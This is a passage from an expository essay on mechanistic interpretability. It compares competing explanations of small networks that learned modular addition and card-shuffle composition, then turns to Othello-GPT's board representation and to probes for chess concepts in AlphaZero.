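The training curves are even stronger evidence, because the description was not designed to fit them. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the pairs and did not use the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to depend on them even for pairs it had memorised, although its performance on new pairs had not yet improved. That performance jumped afterwards,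 as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. The researchers had picked the frequencies by looking at the finished network, which guaranteed that they would matter by the end of training, but not that they would matter so long before the jump.

This comes close to a reduction in Nagel's sense. If the network's directions do encode these sines and cosines, the correct answer to every sum follows by trigonometry. The second step is the least well supported because it requires multiplication, while neurons add up their inputs and set negative sums to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that products of sines and cosines at a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons, but they did not derive this approximation from how the neurons work.

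### Clocks and pizzas

The same description of how a network represents its inputs can fit networks that use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much of each input to pass on. In the other, they fixed the attention to pass on both inputs equally. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The first used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, but the second used one that nobody had described before.

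They call this second algorithm the Pizza. It starts from the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle. In the example modulo 6, the number 4 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 5 is at (0.5, −0.87), so the halfway point is (0, −0.87). For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3 modulo 6, it is (0, 0.87). The halfway points of all pairs with this sum lie on the same vertical line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the halfway point. The Pizza requires absolute values, which neurons can compute easily, whereas the Clock requires multiplication.

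The method fails for 0 and 3. They are on opposite sides of the circle, so their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The Pizza's score for *c* is

|cos *w*(*a* − *b*)/2| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the halfway point from the centre. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident about numbers that are nearly opposite.

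Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of its circles, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*. Keeping three circles raised it to 91.4%, because the pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The Clock network was 100% accurate with three circles. For single circles of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the scores, but the Clock formula also explained about 75%. A high percentage of explained variance is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless researchers compare it with the percentage for a rival algorithm.

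Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks used more complicated procedures that did not involve circles, and some ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. The description "it puts the numbers on a circle and finds the angle of their sum" is true of both the Clock and the Pizza, so it doesn't explain how a network does the addition.

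Later work has extended the account. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while transformers use far fewer, and proposes a more abstract algorithm to cover both. Because this algorithm is more general, it gives less detail about what any one network does. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, at least when each number always has the same picture. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the account to predict that a network whose structure leaves it less freedom to memorise without using waves should skip the long delay before it generalises. This is a demanding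 test, because a wrong account would lead to a bad design.

### Shuffles as matrices

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. One member must change nothing when combined with another, as 0 does in addition, and every member must have a partner that undoes it. When three or more members are combined, the placement of brackets must not affect the result. The ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, with 120 members. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters.

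In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They interpreted the networks using representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups with matrices (square tables of numbers). A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations. For shuffles, the simplest useful representation is the sign, which assigns 1 to any shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Another, the standard representation, assigns each shuffle a matrix with four rows and four columns. Both are irreducible, which means they don't split into smaller representations.

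In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose, the network looks up the matrices for shuffles *a* and *b* and multiplies them. For each possible answer *c*, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is largest when *c* is the right answer, because undoing *c* then puts every card back where it started. With rotations, the trace is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so the algorithm for modular addition is a special case.

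In the network they studied most closely, the sign and standard representations accounted for almost everything in the weights that encode the inputs and for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Most neurons belonged to the standard representation, and only 11.3% of the variation in their activations corresponded to the matrix of the combined shuffle. But removing this part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the parts for the separate inputs had no effect. Networks trained from different random starting weights often used different representations. The researchers concluded that the general algorithm was universal but that the representations each network learned were partly arbitrary.

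### Cosets in the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated this experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion, though their explanation also uses textbook mathematics. The shuffles that leave the fifth card in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Combining each of them with the same further shuffle produces a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that move the fifth card to first place. The 120 shuffles divide into five cosets, one for each place where the card can end up.

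In their account, one kind of neuron checks whether two shuffles together move the fifth card to first place. It receives one number from each shuffle:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the fifth card to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves the card in this place to first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to second place and the second shuffle moves the card in second place to first, the numbers are −2 and 2. They add up to zero, so the neuron is inactive. If the second shuffle instead leaves the card in first place where it is, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2. The neuron is then active, which shows that the fifth card has not reached first place. Other mismatches give negative sums, which the neuron sets to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Enough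 facts of the form "this card is not in that place" identify the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. More than 99% of the neurons passed their basic test for responding to cosets, most by a huge margin. In 126 of the 128 five-card networks, removing the neurons that failed the test didn't affect accuracy. The researchers also predicted the effects of several interventions. They expected that reversing the sign of the numbers from one shuffle would stop the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing both signs made no difference, as they predicted. They expected replacing each negative sum with its absolute value to help, because a single neuron could then detect every mismatch, and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The theory of matrix multiplication gave no reason to expect this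 last result.

They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the sign representation. They argued that most of the evidence for the earlier account was also consistent with the networks using cosets. For example, the trace in the standard representation equals the number of cards that the combined shuffle and the candidate answer send to the same place, minus one. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore produce scores that look as if it had calculated a trace.

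### The structure that both descriptions missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both descriptions were correct about individual neurons, but that neither explained how the neurons together produce the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how neurons that only add and clip could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had said which sums must be zero but very little about the others, and the network would make mistakes if many of those were close to zero too. They had also left out the constants the network adds to its scores.

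The missing structure is easiest to picture with four cards. If we label the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, from 1 to 4, each shuffle of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners in the same way. For five cards, the equivalent figure has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions, and the matrices of the standard representation rearrange them. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a *ρ*-set, after the usual symbol for a representation.

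They found that each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of corners, so a complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons. All the neurons also depend on one shared direction in the four-dimensional space. Their contributions add up to a score that depends only on how a candidate answer differs from the correct one, so a complete circuit that gives the right answer for one pair of shuffles does so for every pair.

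Wu and colleagues prove that a single neuron's response to one of its inputs has this form exactly when it fits both of the earlier descriptions, so each of the earlier teams had recognised part of the same structure. The new account also explains a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. Networks learn a second representation much less often than the standard one, even though its matrices are the same size. The second representation's smallest *ρ*-set has ten points, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

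### Explanations that shorten a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which had tested it on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The idea is that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. A program computes this minimum from the network's weights and the proposed explanation. If the explanation is false, the minimum may be too low to be useful, but it must never exceed the true accuracy.

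Their program has four steps:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the smallest lead that the right answer could have over any other in the ideal network.
3. It calculates how much of this lead the differences between the ideal network and the real one could remove.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

If the right answer leads by at least 5 points and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. This is a proof, and the faster the program runs, the shorter the proof. Testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, so an explanation is credited only if it shortens the proof. A complicated map that works like a look-up table probably wouldn't be credited, because the program would still have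 to go through the inputs one by one.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. The coset explanation guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%, which is true of any network. They give no separate figure for the explanation based on matrix multiplication, but say they could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. Their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half.

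When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks did not fit the new explanation. In some, the neurons did not share a single direction, and in others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. The researchers suspect that these networks only approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues had found that networks for modular addition approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Among the 55 networks without either defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

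A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weaker evidence against it, because whoever turns the explanation into a program may make assumptions that are more pessimistic than necessary. Wu and colleagues say that this could have happened with the cosets, so the figure of 0% does not show that cosets explain nothing. Interventions have the opposite weakness. The earlier ones could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them did little to confirm it, because the results went in the same direction when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that they knew did not fit the explanation.

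### What a short proof rewards

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the dispute over shuffles to ask how researchers should choose between explanations that both seem to work. They require an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace causes step by step and make testable predictions. They then compare explanations by their virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These virtues come from several traditions in the philosophy of science and include accuracy, simplicity, fruitfulness (success with observations the explanation was not built to fit) and unification (connecting observations that seemed separate).

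Another virtue, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it for an explanation *E* with the quantity

log P(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where P(*x* | *E*) is the probability that *E* gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it increases this quantity. The coset explanation does badly by the informal version of this standard, because one could change many of the neurons' values without contradicting it.

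Compact proofs directly reward accurate and simple explanations, because researchers want the highest guarantee from the fastest program. They also favour precise explanations, because vague ones force the program to allow for the worst case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method promising for these reasons. Jaburi also helped apply it to the shuffling networks, so their endorsement is not independent, but their reasons can be judged on their merits.

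Running time is only one measure of simplicity. Others are the number of things an explanation mentions and the length of its description, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field has not settled which to use. A program could also check an explanation quickly even if no person could follow it. The guarantee also doesn't measure whether an explanation shows why networks learn one representation rather than another, though the *ρ*-set account's ability to explain this is some of the best evidence for it. It is also unclear whether the method can work for large models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the main obstacle as small errors without any pattern, which accumulate until the guarantee is useless.

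The work on these small networks shows that recognising a concept can fall far short of an explanation. Representations and cosets are well-understood concepts, and the researchers who recognised them were right that they fitted the neurons. In Nagel's terms, they had good bridge principles, but the networks' accuracy did not follow from them. Wu and colleagues derived the accuracy of some of the networks using an idea that required only standard mathematics, though they had to invent a name for it. All 100 networks fit both of the earlier descriptions, including those for which the new explanation fails, so recognising the familiar concepts did not reveal what was missing. Wu and colleagues discovered that they did not understand those networks by trying to prove that they worked.

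## The board inside a model trained on Othello moves

The researchers who studied arithmetic recognised the mathematics only after looking inside their networks, but Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) knew what they were looking for before they began. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and tested whether it represented the state of the board, which its training data never showed.

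In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on each square.

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer. Its input is a list of squares such as C5 and C4, but each name is an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the data indicates that the squares form a grid. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers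 trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

### Probes for black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 27.6% at the same layer of an untrained model. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

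*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this as the best-known evidence that a language model can develop a world model, an internal representation of whatever produced its training data. But it cautions that a non-linear probe may itself have computed the board. The untrained model's activations also contain information about the moves, yet non-linear probes had error rates above 25% on them. Training must therefore have added something the probes relied on, although they may still have computed part of the board.

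The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors the illegal moves that the model predicted and the legal moves that it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Memorised games could not explain the result on those boards.

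Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board and uses it to predict moves. They also concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Probes for mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the conclusion about non-linearity. Using the version trained on random games, they replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) and "yours". Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, slightly better than non-linear probes for black and white.

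Four moves show how the labels differ. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black's move to C5 turns D5 black. White's move to C4 turns D4 white. Black's move to D3 turns D4 black again. White's move to C2 then turns D3 white.

| Move | Next to play | D5 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
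| 2. White C4 | Black | black, mine | white, yours |
| 3. Black D3 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| 4. White C2 | Black | black, mine | black, mine |

D5 stays black throughout, but its relative label changes after every move. D4 changes colour twice and is "yours" until the fourth move.

Algebra explains why linear probes failed on the original labels. Let *r* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *rt* = 1 and white when *rt* = −1. Suppose the activations encode *r* and *t* along two directions. A linear probe for colour computes *ar* + *bt* + *k*, which must be positive for black and negative for white. A disc is black when *r* and *t* are equal, so *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must both be positive. Their sum is 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. A disc is white when *r* and *t* differ,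 and the same reasoning requires *k* to be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product *rt*.

The relative labels suit the model's task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. A line of "your" discs must end in one of "mine". Nanda and colleagues also found that some parts of the model's attention mechanism use only every second move, and therefore only one player's moves.

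Because the encoding is linear, an experimenter can change the owner of a disc by adding a multiple of one vector at each layer. After the four moves above, Black can play B3, B4, C3, D2, E3, F3 or F4. If D4 were white, B4 and F4 would be illegal and the other five moves would stay legal. So adding the "yours" direction for D4 should remove exactly those two moves from the predictions. In 1,000 such tests, Nanda and colleagues found an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. This was about as good as Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

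In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested both sets of labels against a baseline that uses who placed a disc on each square and when, but ignores later colour changes. For the black and white labels, the baseline was 80% accurate and a linear probe 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the model had registered any colour changes. For the relative labels, the baseline was 81% accurate and the probe 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

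### A corrected target or a new description

Li and colleagues chose in advance to look for black and white, the obvious concepts, and got a misleading picture of how the model encodes the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". But the revised labels, "mine" and "yours", are also human concepts, familiar to every Othello player. The first labels gave researchers something to test and revise, but the evidence for the revised ones came from predictions about new games and altered boards. As with the curve detectors, that evidence would be just as strong if the concepts had been new to humans.

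Revising a probe's target labels after a poor match is risky, because any direction divides positions into two groups, and researchers with enough freedom could invent a label for each division. Here they had very little freedom, because a single rule swaps the labels on alternate turns for every square, without referring to the model's activations. The new labels also explain why non-linear probes for the old ones had worked so well, and Patricia Churchland's account of corrected vocabularies requires such an explanation.

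Unlike Kepler's third law, the old description was true. D5 is black after the first move. The two descriptions of the whole board also carry the same information, as long as neither player has had to pass. Each move adds one disc, so anyone can work out whose turn it is from the number of discs, then translate "mine" and "yours" into colours or the reverse.

The labels "D5 is mine" and "D5 is black" are true in different positions, so a bridge principle that identified a direction with "D5 is black" would be wrong about half the time. Nanda and colleagues corrected the bridge principles for individual directions but did not change the claim that the model tracks the board.

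*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to an unseen listener who calls out legal moves and turns out to be keeping a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the board. The comparison illustrates the surviving claim well, but it suggests the original labels, black and white. To match the model's encoding, the listener would have to swap every seed after each move except those for discs that had just changed colour.

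One could object that the choice of labels is a matter of taste. Nanda and colleagues take this objection seriously. They imagine a model that computes gravity using a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described as encoding distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly. They ask whether the second description is more natural, since Newton's law uses the square, but they leave the question open and suggest that naturalness may depend on who is judging.

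The interventions give a less subjective reason to prefer the relative labels. Adding the same vector makes D4 "yours" whichever player is to move. To turn D4 white, the experimenter must add that vector on Black's turn but push the activations the opposite way on White's. Later layers can use a fixed direction for "yours", whereas to use the colour they would first have to combine that direction with whose turn it is.

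The relative labels may need further revision. The linear probes find a separate direction for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, 192 in all. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) objects that separate probes ignore the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts. A person who understands "mine" can apply it to any square. If the 192 directions had nothing in common, it would be more accurate to say that the model has 64 narrow concepts, one for each square, than the concept *mine*.

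Even so, this case comes closer to meeting Nagel's derivability condition than the airplane unit did. From the rules of Othello and bridge principles for the squares, one can derive which moves the model should predict on a board that has never occurred, then check whether it predicts them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also uses the term "bridge principles" here, but for the convention that assigns each input symbol to a square and the rule that turns a list of moves into a board. Those are facts about the game and its notation, whereas the principles that link the board to the activations need experimental evidence.

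### A board worked out by local rules

A person would work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a 60-move game. Othello-GPT has eight, so it must work out the board some other way.

Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 found one in an early layer that follows a specific rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often correct, because A4 is on the edge of the board, and a disc placed there may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. If the move trapped discs in another direction instead, later layers have to correct the error. The neuron does not apply this rule to other columns. The researchers' best guess was that the model combines many such rules and has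 no general procedure for changing the colours of discs, though they could not rule one out.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite this work as finding "bags of heuristics" and no coherent world model. But local rules can together produce a board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow simple rules, but accepts that the model updates a linear representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. On this view, the model uses the rules to compute the board.

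The rules count against the stronger claim that the model has the concept of trapping a disc. Someone who understands trapping can recognise it anywhere on the board. If the model needs a different rule for each place, it has learned to get the right result without learning what the places have in common.

Nanda and colleagues found a more direct problem for the claim that the model uses its internal board to predict moves. If it did so consistently, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves often appeared first. This also happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move.

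The model still used the board in those positions, however. Changing its board representation in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention. Most likely, the model has several mechanisms for predicting moves, and only some of them use the board representation.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the term for any internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. Local rules that yield the right board would satisfy this definition, but so would a layer that only stored the list of moves, because the board follows from the moves. The definition is useful only with a limit on how the reconstruction works and evidence that the model uses the result. *MetaOthello* also makes the board harder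 to reconstruct by varying the rules of the game, so that the same list of moves leads to different boards.

### Whether the model treats equal boards alike

Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, after which the same continuations are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in two tests that do not require looking at activations. A model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after two lists that lead to the same board, and different continuations after lists that lead to different boards. The difference may appear only several moves later.

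Checking only whether the next move is legal is a much weaker test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that chose columns at random would have no information about the board, but its moves would be legal in more than 99% of positions.

The researchers applied their two tests to both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both tests, while the version trained on championship games did badly on both. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, the championship version failed to treat the two alike. The researchers also forced the models to continue from detours, moves that the models had not chosen. The random-game version still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship version failed immediately.

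The original probes had not revealed such a large difference. Non-linear probes on the championship version had an error rate of 9.4% at the best layer, far lower than on an untrained model. That is still about six wrong squares per board, which can easily change which moves are legal. A probe can therefore do much better than chance on a model that fails to track the board.

The evidence that the model represents the board is strongest for the version trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues studied. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes earlier work that found linear board representations even in single-layer transformers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the question to several other language models. The championship version's failure is a reason not to assume that a model has such a representation just because it usually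 predicts legal moves.

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model relies on the board when it learns a new task. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a small number of labelled games. A network that groups games by their boards should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The test depends only on whether two boards are equal, so researchers could not turn a failure into a success by describing the boards in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of colour.

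Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict Othello moves and scored each from 0 to 1 on how well it treated equal boards alike and how well it distinguished different ones. Their transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to generalise by board. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, its board often had some squares wrong but exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They infer that the networks group games by which moves are legal next.

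This does not refute the earlier findings about Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues tested networks they had trained themselves, and they say they are studying how a model learns, not what a fixed model encodes. They object that probes cannot show which of several possible encodings a model uses, but the interventions on Othello-GPT were designed to show this.

The preference for legal moves may also arise near the output. In Othello-GPT, the error rate of non-linear probes rises from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth, so the board becomes harder to read just before the model makes its prediction. Further training might build on the legal moves encoded near the output and make little use of the board in earlier layers, though nobody has shown that this explains the low scores.

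If it does, the board representation is real but has a narrow use. People who can picture an Othello board can answer questions they have never considered, such as whether Black has more discs along the edges. Vafa and colleagues gave their networks this task and two similar ones, and the networks that had scored higher on generalising by board also learned the new tasks better. Passing such tests would be evidence that a model has something like a player's concept of the board. Predicting legal moves requires only the part of that concept that determines where the next disc can go.

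## Chess concepts in AlphaZero, named and unnamed

The image classifiers learned from photographs that people had taken and sorted, so it is not very surprising that some of their units match human words. AlphaZero is a better test of whether a network can arrive at human concepts independently. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it started with random weights and played against itself until it was stronger than any human player. If its network has a concept such as king safety, it did not learn it from people.

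AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would by itself. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, and the improved network then plays the next games. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so it already contains the distinction between "mine" and "yours" that Othello-GPT had to learn.

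### Probes for a chess engine's concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for human chess concepts. They took many of their definitions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written human chess knowledge as formulas. One formula scores king safety, another scores how freely the pieces can move, and a total score combines these and the other scores. The researchers added 116 definitions of their own, mostly for simpler concepts, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. They were therefore searching for formulas, which only approximate what a grandmaster means by a term like "king safety".

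For each concept they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. A penalty on the weights forced each probe to use only a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. They scored most of the probes with

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the concept's value in a position, *ĉ* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If three positions have the values −1, 0 and 1 and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and 0.5, then *r*² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

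An earlier and longer version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports more results. Probes for Stockfish's total score had an *r*² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 of the million training steps onwards. Probes also did well at detecting whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Detecting a checkmate threat requires looking one move ahead, so some of the calculation happens in the network rather than in the search.

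Many concepts became much easier for probes to detect in AlphaZero at around 32,000 training steps. Probes usually did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, and they scored zero on random labels, so training had made the information more accessible. A second training run gave similar results.

Probes did relatively badly on some concepts, including Stockfish's overall threat score and the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. For a few concepts, the probes' accuracy stayed close to zero throughout. Most of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on the probes' weights may have made these concepts harder to detect, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

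Other concepts became harder to predict from AlphaZero's network as it became stronger. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material, which values the pieces on the board, was harder to predict from the later layers. Its score for threats became easier to predict and then harder. The network may have started to value material and threats differently from Stockfish, or to encode them non-linearly.

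The researchers tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result from the concepts alone, to see how they relate to its judgement of a position. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values beginners learn. Among the more general concepts, material became important early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats became much more important from about 32,000 training steps.

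Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached a similar conclusion by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and that the version from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 mainly because it understood king safety better. Because he relied on the moves rather than on probes, the two kinds of evidence support each other.

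But neither involved intervening on the network. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, and that the network may encode something that merely accompanies the human concept. Even changing the position on the board would not always separate the concept from what accompanies it. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attack, moving the queen to safety would put the king in check. The evidence that AlphaZero *uses* these concepts is therefore weaker than the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board.

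### What the probes left unpredicted

An *r*² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unpredicted. The figure measures how much of Stockfish's formula one can recover from AlphaZero's network. A network could encode the whole formula and thousands of other distinctions, so the figure doesn't show how much of the network the formula describes, or how much of AlphaZero's chess knowledge is foreign to people.

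The missing quarter could also come from the probe. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron for each square, which is active if a queen on that square can be captured. A probe limited to a few neurons would use those for the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the others, even though the network has all the information. The network may also lack part of the concept, or it may evaluate some positions differently from Stockfish.

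They found signs of such a difference in the positions with the most extreme 0.05% of errors. In twelve of these positions, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Their explanation is that Stockfish searches further whenever pieces are being exchanged, so its formula does not have to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for captures still to come. This mismatch is informative, but it covers very few positions, and the researchers expect many of the other errors to be simple failures of the probe.

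The later layers are a better reason to suspect that AlphaZero has concepts missing from the list. For many concepts, the probes' scores stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the remaining layers must either be choosing moves or computing something else. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into components without human labels, and could not explain most of the components in the later layers. Some of the unexplained components may match familiar ideas that nobody thought to include, and others may be cases of Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem, in which a network relies on something useful for which people have no concept.

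### Concepts taken from the search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts of this second kind and teach them to people. Because nobody knew how to label examples of these concepts, they started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 60% against the other, so the difference between them was something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

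In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and other lines that it explored and rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept is more strongly present in the preferred line. They looked for a vector *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ > *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every move *t*, where *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation in a rejected one. If the point of the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the method chooses one with few non-zero entries. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and then (3, 1) in the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) in the rejected one. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) both work, and the method would choose (1, 0). Comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones narrows the choice further.

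A vector found this way may encode a familiar concept, or something that applies only to the position it came from, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. For the first, they collected other positions in which the same vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one, and called these the concept's prototypes. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, trained this "student" on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

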